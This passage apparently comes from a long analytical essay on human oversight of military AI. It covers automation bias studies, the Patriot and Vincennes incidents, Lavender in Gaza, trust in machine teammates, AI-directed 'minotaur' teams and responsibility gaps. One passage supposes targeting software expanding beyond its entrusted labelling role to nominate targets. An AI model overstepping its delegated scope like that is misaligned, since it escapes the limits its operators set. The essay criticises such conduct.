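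As with target nomination in the strait, better software can leave the team worse off if reviewers check its recommendations less carefully. Cutting the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent reduces the number of wrong recommendations in 1,000 from 50 to 20. A reviewer who used to miss 10 of the 50 must still catch at least half of the 20 to avoid letting more errors through than before.

More recommendations mean more errors and usually less time to find each one. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If twenty people divided 1,000 recommendations among themselves over a ten-hour shift, each recommendation would get 12 minutes of one person's time, or 2.4 minutes if there were 5,000.

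The number of targets that software proposes can also change what people decide, even when the software makes no errors. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with software that might produce fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies used to leave many alone, partly because they could not reach them all. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, argues that this restraint disappears as capacity grows. He presents this as theory, and asks whether an army in a bitter urban war would have held back even without such software. If he is right, a reviewer could reject every unlawful target without considering whether the lawful ones were worth attacking.

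### Experiments in which people defer, and in which they don't

Researchers have turned to simulations because measuring *c* in a real war would require knowing which recommendations were wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such simulation. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants weren't told this. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

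| | Experiment 1 (laboratory, 135 people) | Experiment 2 (online, 423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A machine that displayed its assessment in a text box swayed people almost as often as a talking humanoid did. People reversed an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one, which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

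By then, these participants had no evidence in front of them to ignore. They had only a fading memory, in which they were only moderately confident, and nothing ever revealed that the robot was guessing. The results therefore apply most to people who cannot check, such as the operator when she has not seen the boat.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to follow it, and the tendency levelled off among the best informed.

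In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. When the algorithm gave wrong advice about aircraft that participants could identify for themselves, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates were adjusted for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task.

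The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot separate its effect from other differences between the groups. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became familiar. The cadets were also far better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The adjustment for skill should correct for some of this gap.

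Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because it includes everyone who did not change their answer. The total number of rounds suggests that some of these people had already given the answer the algorithm recommended. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer when the algorithm agreed would then be counted as averse to algorithms.

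The largest of these military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), provides better evidence of aversion. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

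This finding counts against the common assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines, and it doesn't support the idea that people rely more on software as the moral stakes rise. But the study compares trust in two sources, and a soldier could trust software less than an analyst while still approving most of the software's mistakes. Explanations that raise approval are an improvement only if the recommendations should be approved. Shereshevsky himself warns against drawing too much from one study.

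Senior American officers also say they trust AI selectively. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers said they trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left humans some control. The survey concerned strategic advice and recorded stated attitudes, which may be a poor guide to how the same officers would act when tired and facing a queue of targets.

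### The person with the camera

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at UNSW Canberra ran experiments with on-screen labels, or "vision AI". Their full account contains a more troubling result than the one presented at the 2025 Military Ethics Workshop. Officer cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and produced a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The clips had a correct label, a wrong label or none, and the labels were mock-ups modelled on those of Athena AI. Fifty-four cadets watched clear footage in August 2024, and another 27 watched a blurred version in September.

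The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group. With clear footage, cadets made the correct decision 78.6 per cent of the time with accurate labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with accurate ones, presumably by chance. Many cadets said that after one wrong label they stopped trusting the rest.

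The object the person was carrying mattered far more. For someone in military clothing in the clear footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision, based on the statistical model, was 94 per cent if the object was a rifle and 32 per cent if it was the camera. The correct decision about the camera was to hold fire, so by that estimate cadets shot about two out of three people holding one. In the blurred footage, they shot about four out of five. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape. They also say that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

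Accurate labels did not help, though they should have. Most cadets remained sure of their decisions even when they were wrong. The study had 81 participants and reused actors across clips, so it cannot establish how often this would happen in the field. It does show why a lack of automation bias does not guarantee good judgement, because these cadets relied on their own eyes and many of them shot the wrong person.

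### From the laboratory to combat

All these experiments were short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the UNSW session about 20. That is long enough for automation bias to appear, but not complacency, and certainly not loss of skill. A cadet who stays alert for 15 minutes may not stay alert in the sixth hour of a night patrol.

The error rates were also unrealistic. In Holbrook's simulations the robot's opinions were random. About half of the advice at West Point and half of the visible labels at UNSW were wrong. People who notice that many errors have good reason to become suspicious. A fielded system that was right 95 times out of 100 would give its users little reason for doubt, and the 2016 review suggests that they would then miss more of its mistakes. The high error rate in the cadets' study probably makes military users look more vigilant than they would be with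 such a system.

At West Point and in Holbrook's simulations, participants also made their own identification before they heard the machine's. The operator in the strait sees the machine's label first, perhaps before looking at the boat. Someone who has already committed to an answer has a position to defend, so the operator seems likely to defer to the machine more than those participants did.

The Israeli study used military participants and a copy of a system that armed forces use, so its people and software are the closest to those in real operations. But its participants knew that nobody would die. In combat, fear or anger might make a person more suspicious of the machine, or more willing to accept any target it suggests. Until researchers test crews over long shifts in which errors are rare, any single value for *c* in combat is a guess.

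### Vincennes and Patriot

The cruiser *Vincennes* had correct data aboard when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew misreported it. The US Navy's inquiry blamed stress and a tendency to fit new information to the attack that the crew expected. Kahn and colleagues oversimplify the case by treating it as algorithm aversion, in which the Aegis combat system identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. A person still had to conclude from the system's readings that the aircraft was civilian, and the crew can hardly have rejected readings that they had not taken in.

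The case shows that accurate information in a ship's computers may never reach the person who decides. Nobody had used Aegis to decide whether to fire, so the case is not evidence that it would have spared the airliner if it had controlled the missiles.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both aircrew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.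 On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

It would be unfair to blame this on lazy operators. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. The Patriot crews had largely learned to keep *c* low, which made sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation kills the people the battery protects. But the war brought tens of thousands of friendly flights and only a handful of enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody.

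Investigators study disasters, so neither case shows how often crews were right to overrule a machine or to trust it. The Patriot shootdowns show the harm that over-trust can cause, but it does not follow that giving crews more discretion would have saved lives overall.

### Target recommendation in Gaza

Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the output of Israeli software used in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the report, Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each suspect before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that about one in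 ten identifications was wrong. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) discusses how to reconcile such allegations with the opposing account.

Sharma reports in the *Journal of Defence Studies* that the Israeli military says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must verify targets independently. An article in *JUSTICE* states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds to review each target was probably wrong. By this account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

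If the *+972* figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking only that the target was male would catch almost none of those errors, because men whom the software had wrongly marked would pass. Spending a full minute on the same check would not have caught more. The figures do not show how many of the 3,700 died, because not everyone on the list was attacked.

In the *Post*'s version, the moral problem remains but shifts to the choice of cut-off score. A commander who accepts a lower score adds less certain names to the list, so *N* and *e* both rise. The officer who approves a strike may never learn the cut-off. The same can happen with proportionality. A report in the NZ Herald quotes a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level terrorist. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human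 rights group that relies on soldiers' testimony, puts the later figure at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member. The military replies that its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict. If ratios like these did govern strikes, someone had made most of the proportionality judgement before the approving officer saw the file.

We cannot judge how good the human checks were in Gaza from the public evidence, because Israel has not published records of what the software recommended, what reviewers rejected and who the targets turned out to be. The scale of destruction alone is not evidence of what the software contributed, since commanders could have chosen a similar campaign without it.

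### When approval is a judgement

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. One way to check whether an operator is still exercising judgement is to ask what she would have done if the machine had been wrong. When she approves a strike on a boat, she is exercising judgement if she would probably have refused had the boat been a trawler. Otherwise, her approval is a formality, however seriously she gave it.

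On this test, an operator can agree with the machine and still exercise judgement. If she opens the camera picture, sees a missile launcher and approves the strike, she has judged, even if it takes her four seconds. But she needs evidence independent of the machine's label, enough time to use it and a real option to refuse. She also has to answer the right question. An officer who confirms only that a target is male has not judged whether he may be killed.

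A high approval rate is little evidence of whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose she approves 950 of 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. She may have refused those 50, or she may have refused 50 good ones and approved every mistake. Planting known errors can show how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An air force could put twenty false targets into an exercise and count how many the operator refuses. If she refuses six, *c*, the share of errors she catches, is about 0.3, and nobody should describe her approval as an effective safeguard.

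It is sometimes acceptable for human approval to be a formality. When a crew switch a gun to automatic against incoming missiles, they make their judgement in advance, and having to press a button for each shot might only add delay. But it is wrong to present pressing the button as a judgement when it is a formality. Engineers may then tolerate more errors because they expect the operator to catch them, while the operator relaxes because engineers have tested the software. The operator may also take the blame when a strike goes wrong.

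Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a machine's advice, or giving the advice only when they ask for it. In the strait, the operator could classify the boat from the camera picture before the software's label appears. She would need more than twenty seconds to do this. The air force would therefore have to set the alarm to trigger when boats are further away, which would cause more false alarms, or stop relying on her to catch the software's mistakes.

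## Trust in a machine teammate, and who directs whom

An operator who cannot check every label must trust some of them. Devitt and colleagues use a model in which trust between people has two parts, competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). A person can have one without the other. A passenger may feel safer with a well-meaning friend at the wheel than in a self-driving car, even if the car drives better.

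Software can be competent, but Devitt and colleagues say it has no integrity of its own. If the patrol software marks a label as doubtful, the people who built and run it deserve the credit for that honesty. If they removed some of the warnings because customers found them annoying, the operator could not tell from her screen. Much of her trust in the software is therefore trust in these people, whom she will probably never meet.

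### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier drew the best-known distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On her account, to trust someone is to rely on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep those habits for their sake. People can even rely on an enemy, as in Devitt and colleagues' example of planning countermeasures around the known flight path of an adversary's drone.

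By Baier's standard, the operator relies on the software but does not trust it. The difference matters in practice because people with good will also help in situations nobody planned for. A human colleague who wants her to succeed may mention something odd that he was never asked to look for. The software's record of labelling boats gives her no reason to expect that kind of help, so she should rely on it only for what its testers have tested.

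Baier also treats trust as giving someone a particular thing to look after, with some discretion about how. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well. Adaptive autonomy carries a similar risk. If an air force lets software label boats and the software starts nominating targets too, it has gone beyond what the air force entrusted to it, even if its nominations are good.

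Other philosophers think Baier's account of trust requires too much. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting good will. C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* and argues that we can trust objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. If it fails, she may feel betrayed, as people do by their own shaking hands, because she had come to treat it as part of herself.

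Nguyen's account fits what happens at a console rather well. He also thinks that people with limited attention have to stop questioning most of what they depend on. An operator could not supervise four aircraft while doubting every altitude reading. But if she no longer opens the camera picture, she has stopped questioning the machine's labels too. Designers and trainers need to decide which of the machine's outputs she may safely stop questioning, and these should not include a label that could lead to a strike.

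Armed forces do not need trust in Baier's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, and it is sensible to monitor and constrain a weapon. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland writes that developers talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers ask whether a responsible human can reliably guide it. Using a system also does not prove that anyone trusts it. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt points out that people accept unreasonable privacy policies to use apps and websites. An operator ordered to use the patrol software has even less choice.

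### What 65 per cent confidence means

Engineers usually aim for calibrated trust, which is reliance on a machine that matches how dependable it is in the case at hand. In principle, an operator can learn how dependable the machine is by comparing its labels with what the boats turn out to be. In war she may seldom find out what they were, especially if they have been sunk. Devitt and colleagues warn that people tend to see a new technology working and do not learn its limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems, and that fewer studies cover machine learning than older, scripted automation.

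One remedy is for the machine to report how confident it is. An American general, Richard Ross Coffman, has said that any information from a machine "should come with a confidence factor". The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right:

share of labels that are right, among those given with confidence *p* = *p*

Suppose the software labels 100 boats as attack craft, each with 65 per cent confidence. If the figure is calibrated, about 65 are attack craft and 35 are not. The operator could reasonably send an aircraft to look at all 100, since the mistakes would waste only fuel and time. Firing at all 100 would destroy about 35 mislabelled boats. How much she should rely on the label therefore depends on what she means to do with it as well as on its accuracy. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, similarly says that the right level of trust in military teams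 varies with the context.

The figure misleads when the object belongs to no class that the software was trained on. Many classifiers give each class a raw score, *z*, and turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all the classes

Suppose developers trained the patrol software to classify vessels only as attack craft, fishing boats or ferries, and it now encounters an inflatable raft full of refugees. The scores below are invented.

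| Class | Raw score | Confidence | Raw score, all lowered by 10 | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack craft | 2 | 65% | −8 | 65% |
| Fishing boat | 1 | 24% | −9 | 24% |
| Ferry | 0.25 | 11% | −9.75 | 11% |

The percentages have to add up to 100, so none is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores, so lowering every score by 10 leaves them unchanged, even though such a drop might mean that the raft resembles nothing in the training data. The operator still sees 65 per cent, although the chance that the label is right is zero.

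A few such objects can also lower the overall accuracy. If 20 of the 100 boats are refugee rafts, all misidentified, and the figure is accurate for the other 80, the software gets 52 right instead of 65. The screen does not distinguish the rafts from the other boats.

Devitt and colleagues conclude that a system should also report whether any of its classes fits the object, and that softmax cannot provide this information. They cite a method by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani that runs the same picture through the network many times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. If the answers vary widely, the picture is probably unfamiliar to the network. The method can still miss an unfamiliar object if the network gives it the same wrong label every time.

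Even for familiar objects, a single percentage leaves out a lot. Research on intelligence analysts, which Devitt and colleagues also cite, separates the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information could change the assessment. The last is probably the most useful to the operator. A figure of 65 per cent from one blurred frame is a reason to get another, but the same figure after an hour of clear pictures means more looking is unlikely to help.

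### When explanations help

Confidence figures are one kind of transparency, which Devitt and colleagues define as an operator's awareness of what a machine is doing, deciding and intending. The research they review suggests that some transparency improves people's understanding of the situation and lowers their workload, while too much makes them perform worse. The experiment with Israeli military personnel supports the finding that some transparency helps, since explanations made them more thoughtful about the software's advice.

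Civilian experiments are less encouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's advice, whether or not it was right, on tasks such as judging whether a product review was favourable.

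A machine's explanation can mislead because it often comes from the same process that made the mistake. Suppose the software marks a long shape on a boat's deck as a possible launcher. An operator who had seen only a boat now sees a launcher, even though the shape may be a folded crane. The unmarked camera image would give her better evidence, because she could interpret it for herself.

The engineering guidelines *Ethically Aligned Design*, which Devitt and colleagues cite, say that people should always be able to find out the basis for a decision, but that different users need different amounts of detail. A legal review team can spend a week on the full record, while the operator has only seconds and might do best with the picture and a warning if the object looks unfamiliar.

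### Is the machine a teammate?

Researchers who call machines teammates usually have coordination in mind. The teams that Hagos and colleagues describe share goals and pass information in both directions, so the human can ask for clarification as well as give instructions. The patrol fits this description, since the operator and the aircraft depend on each other to protect the supply ship. Calling an aircraft a teammate can also improve its design, because engineers who think of it that way are more likely to make it announce what it will do next, which people don't expect of a tool.

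Simpson (2011), in *Robots, trust and war*, argues that robots are attractive to send to war because they risk nothing, but that this also makes them particularly hard for people to trust. He concludes that they would make success hard to achieve in counter-insurgency, where armies need the confidence of local people.

But someone can be a teammate without sharing the risk. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the enemy, yet the soldiers she watches over may still regard her as one of them. She cares whether they live and would have to face them if she had been careless, whereas a machine that fails them has nothing comparable at stake.

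A machine teammate has no loyalty, although the Ghost Bat began as the "Loyal Wingman" project. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, which Devitt and colleagues say it did by taking control of the drone and landing it. Unlike a pilot who delivers an aircraft to the enemy, the drone was not a traitor, because it was only responding to a new controller.

Human teammates also have claims on one another. The operator wrongs a colleague if she abandons him at sea, but she does not wrong an uncrewed aircraft if she lets it run out of fuel and crash, though she may waste a great deal of public money. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier distinguished being betrayed from being let down. A sentry who dozes off lets his comrades down without betraying them. A broken sensor can do either only in Nguyen's looser sense.

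The word "teammate" fairly describes how people and machines work together, but it is a poor guide to anyone's obligations. If an air force uses the word in training to encourage trust, it may mislead a pilot into expecting the machine to look out for her, or feeling that she ought to look out for it.

### Soldiers who hold funerals for robots

People become attached to military robots without any encouragement. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they named the robots after wives and girlfriends and felt a loss when one did not come back. Some spoke of holding funerals. The newspaper also reports that soldiers have given robots 21-gun salutes and Purple Hearts, the American medal for the wounded.

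They still sent the robots into minefields. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that they said the possible loss of a robot did not change their decisions. Carpenter also found that they had different expectations of robots than of human teammates. A funeral for a robot may be partly a joke, and soldiers have long named their tanks and aircraft.

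These are soldiers' own accounts of their behaviour. They come from 22 men and one woman in an unusual job, so they cannot represent the whole military. Carpenter was less sure than her interviewees that feelings would not affect their decisions. In University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*, she worries that someone might hesitate to use a robot they see as more than a tool. Her interviewees' robots did not look much like people or animals, and a machine that talks and answers to its name might produce stronger feelings.

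None of this shows that soldiers would risk their lives to rescue a machine. If a soldier did, attachment might not be the reason. Suppose that recovering a damaged robot carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and that without the robot the team would have to approach three bombs by hand, at a risk of 1 in 200 each. Recovering the robot is then about fifteen times safer. A commander should worry if the soldier would make the same trip even with a spare robot in the truck, because the team could use the spare on the bombs instead.

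### Minotaurs and centaurs

So far the person has been in charge of the machine, at least officially. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, named such teams "centaurs", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. People supply the judgement, while machines supply the speed and strength. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect it to become common for an artificial intelligence to direct people. They call these teams "minotaurs", after the creature with a bull's head and a human body.

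Their argument starts from the physical tasks that machines do badly. Software has become good at sorting data and setting priorities, but robots still have trouble crossing mud, snow and rubble and handling awkward objects. This weakness is less obvious in drones because the air has few obstacles. On land and at sea, armed forces will need people to load guns, clear buildings and repair engines long after software can choose targets and routes. Officers may therefore be easier to replace with machines than privates are.

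Software already directs people in some civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, it assigns goods to the places where workers can collect them fastest, so the workers could not find anything without its directions. Long-haul truck drivers follow routes that algorithms assign, while sensors record their speed and driving. In war, the equivalent would be a gun crew who haul and load a weapon that software aims.

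Sparrow and Henschke think a machine can end up in command without anyone deciding to put it there. A battlefield assistant that draws on many sensors will often have more information than the soldier wearing the headset. Once its advice is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers the rest of the squad, so the advice gradually acquires the force of an order. The need for speed adds to the pressure to follow the machine, because a force that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not.

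This account is plausible, but the evidence on automation bias does not support all of it. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's bad advice less often than civilians did, and the Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software. Sparrow and Henschke also suspect that the Phalanx gun is a minotaur, because its crew are unlikely to overrule it. They add that the people who load and repair an autonomous weapon could count as its body. Both claims stretch the idea too far. A captain who always accepts her navigator's advice is still in command if she could refuse it, and a mechanic who services a truck does not take orders from it.

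They admit that the contrast is exaggerated, and that the same team can look like either creature depending on where one draws its boundary. On the strait patrol, for example, the operator tells the aircraft where to go, while the software determines which boats she hears about and how long she has to think.

### Is it wrong for a machine to command people?

Sparrow and Henschke think the case for minotaurs is "remarkably strong". Software that tracks every friendly unit could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, and faster targeting would give the enemy fewer chances to fire. Like Strawser, they hold that commanders should avoid exposing their troops to unnecessary risk. Greater safety is not guaranteed, since the Patriot system's errors killed three friendly airmen in 2003. But soldiers would want it, and they might sensibly prefer a machine that halved their chance of dying to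 a human commander who understood them.

They consider two objections of principle. One comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. A machine cannot respect anybody, so it seems able to treat soldiers only as equipment. The other comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone's arbitrary power. A machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons, so its power may always be arbitrary.

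They reply to both that soldiers are in much the same position under human officers. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and military necessity may require an officer to give orders he could not justify to them in terms of their own interests.

The reply has two weaknesses. Conscripts don't consent, and someone who enlisted in 2015 hardly agreed to take orders from software. An officer's power also has limits that a machine's might lack. His soldiers can ask him for reasons, complain to his superiors and testify against him at a court martial. But an army could preserve these limits. If a named officer sets the software's goals and soldiers can take objections to that officer, most of the republican worry disappears. The Kantian worry remains, though it would be odd to insist on it if the soldiers concerned preferred the machine.

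Sparrow and Henschke also argue that if machines are not allowed to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how they could be allowed to kill people. An army could reply that it owes its own soldiers more than it owes the enemy. That might justify sparing its soldiers a machine commander, but it does not justify exposing civilians to autonomous weapons that might hit them by mistake.

### Refusing an order from a machine

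Soldiers have no general right to refuse dangerous orders, but international law requires them to refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty works only if somebody in the chain of command can see what the order involves. Gun crews seldom can, since they usually receive coordinates rather than a description of the target, but in ordinary artillery the observer who sees the target and the officers who pass on the request can each object. If software picks targets from sensor data and sends them straight to the guns, the crew may be the only people left who could refuse, and they would usually have only the coordinates to judge by.

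It may also be unclear whether a machine's instruction counts as an order. If it is only advice, the crew may ignore it, but they will be blamed if people die as a result. If it has the force of an order, a person must issue it. An army could settle this by issuing every binding instruction in the name of an officer whom the crew can contact. The British panel's request for ways to disagree with a machine would then have a clear meaning. A crew member who sees a school bus beside the target could stop firing and tell someone, and would not be punished simply because the software later proved right.

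Stopping to question an instruction can also get people killed. A soldier who hears "get down" over a headset should get down. The case for a right to refuse is much stronger when the instruction is to attack someone, because then the person harmed by a mistake has had no say in the decision.

A commander still has a duty of care when software gives the detailed orders. Suppose a gun crew of four has fired and the enemy may have located them. Staying to fire again raises the chance of a direct hit, which would kill all four, from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. That adds 0.16 expected deaths. The commander can justify keeping the crew there if the extra rounds would probably save several infantrymen under attack, but probably not if they would only destroy an empty truck.

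Software designed to maximise the number of targets destroyed would give the same instruction in both cases, and might do so while working correctly and with an excellent record of accuracy. To meet his duty of care, the commander has to know what the software is designed to achieve and how much risk to the crew it is set to allow in return. Otherwise he could not tell the crew, or their families, whether they had stayed to protect the infantry or to destroy more targets.

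## Who is responsible when the team causes wrongful harm

Suppose the operator in the strait approves the strike, and the boat turns out to be a trawler. Its crew of four die, although they posed no danger to the supply ship. Their families will want to know who is responsible, and several people besides the operator contributed to the strike.

### Information, freedom and ethical risk

In *Ethics Uplift*, Devitt (2021) holds that people are morally responsible for a decision if they have morally relevant information, are free to act and face a situation with ethical risk. In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm caused by people and AI working together, Devitt (2023) adds that poorly informed people are not to blame unless they kept themselves from finding out.

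A person who meets these conditions deserves blame only if they also contributed significantly to the harm and acted wrongly, whether on purpose, recklessly (foreseeing the harm and doing nothing to prevent it) or negligently (never considering it).

The operator had twenty seconds to decide, with a label but no picture. She was free to refuse, but as far as she knew, the supply ship's crew could have died if she did. It would be harsh to blame her unless she had wasted a chance to look, or had noticed that the software kept misidentifying trawlers and told nobody.

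Her commander is a stronger candidate for responsibility because he had hours to plan. He could have asked how the software performed among fishing boats or kept the patrol further out. If headquarters ordered the patrol and gave him only one operator, he had less freedom, though he could still have objected.

The developer knew that the software would start labelling boats just when the operator was too busy to check them. That knowledge is morally relevant, even if it looked like an engineering detail. The condition of ethical risk matters more for someone involved earlier in the system's development, such as a contractor who labelled harbour photographs for a civilian shipping project before a defence company bought the data. The contractor had no reason to think that lives depended on the work.

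The tester's share of the blame depends on what she reported. If she tested the system only with rested operators and clearly stated this limit, she did her job. If she found that overloaded operators approved most wrong labels and left this out of her summary, she is more to blame than the operator.

The procurer may have chosen one operator instead of two to save money. This person had months to decide, expert advice and an alternative, so all three conditions hold, but investigators who start with the strike may never examine the contract. Finding the procurer at fault would not clear a careless operator, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

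### The argument for a responsibility gap

Perhaps everyone behaved reasonably and the trawler's crew died anyway. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would produce such cases, because nobody controls what they do well enough to take responsibility for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. A weapon is acceptable in a just war only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
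2. The builders are not responsible, because the machine can learn to do things that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If the manufacturer had warned buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the buyers took on that risk.

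An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land off target, and answers for any deaths they cause. Sparrow thinks existing autonomous weapons should be treated the same way. But he says that as machines make more of the decision themselves, blaming the officer becomes unfair.

We could punish the machine only if it could suffer in a way that a grieving relative could take seriously. A machine that could suffer in that way would also have a moral claim on us, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but do not understand enough to bear the blame.

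Human approval does not entirely solve the problem. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for destroying the wrong aircraft if a computer had identified it to him as hostile. The operator in the strait is in much the same position.

The first premise is open to challenge. Sparrow defends it by saying that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. But suppose soldiers would wrongly kill twenty civilians, with someone to blame each time, and machines would kill five, with nobody to blame. Choosing soldiers so that someone can be held responsible would then mean fifteen more deaths, which seems hard to justify.

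### Answering for the decision to deploy

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the premise about the commander. He says that a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they give it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they do not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

By this test, the patrol's commander controlled whether boats in the strait faced a risk of wrongful attack from his aircraft, because they faced it if he sent the patrol and not otherwise. He did not control whether this trawler sank, because on many similar days the software would have labelled it correctly.

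The risk can be large even when each mission looks safe. If the chance of a wrongful strike on one patrol is *p*, and patrols are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* patrols is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each patrol has a 1 in 200 chance (*p*) of ending in a wrongful strike, a commander who orders 100 patrols creates a 39 per cent chance of at least one such strike. He can foresee that a wrongful strike may happen, even though he cannot tell which patrol it would be.

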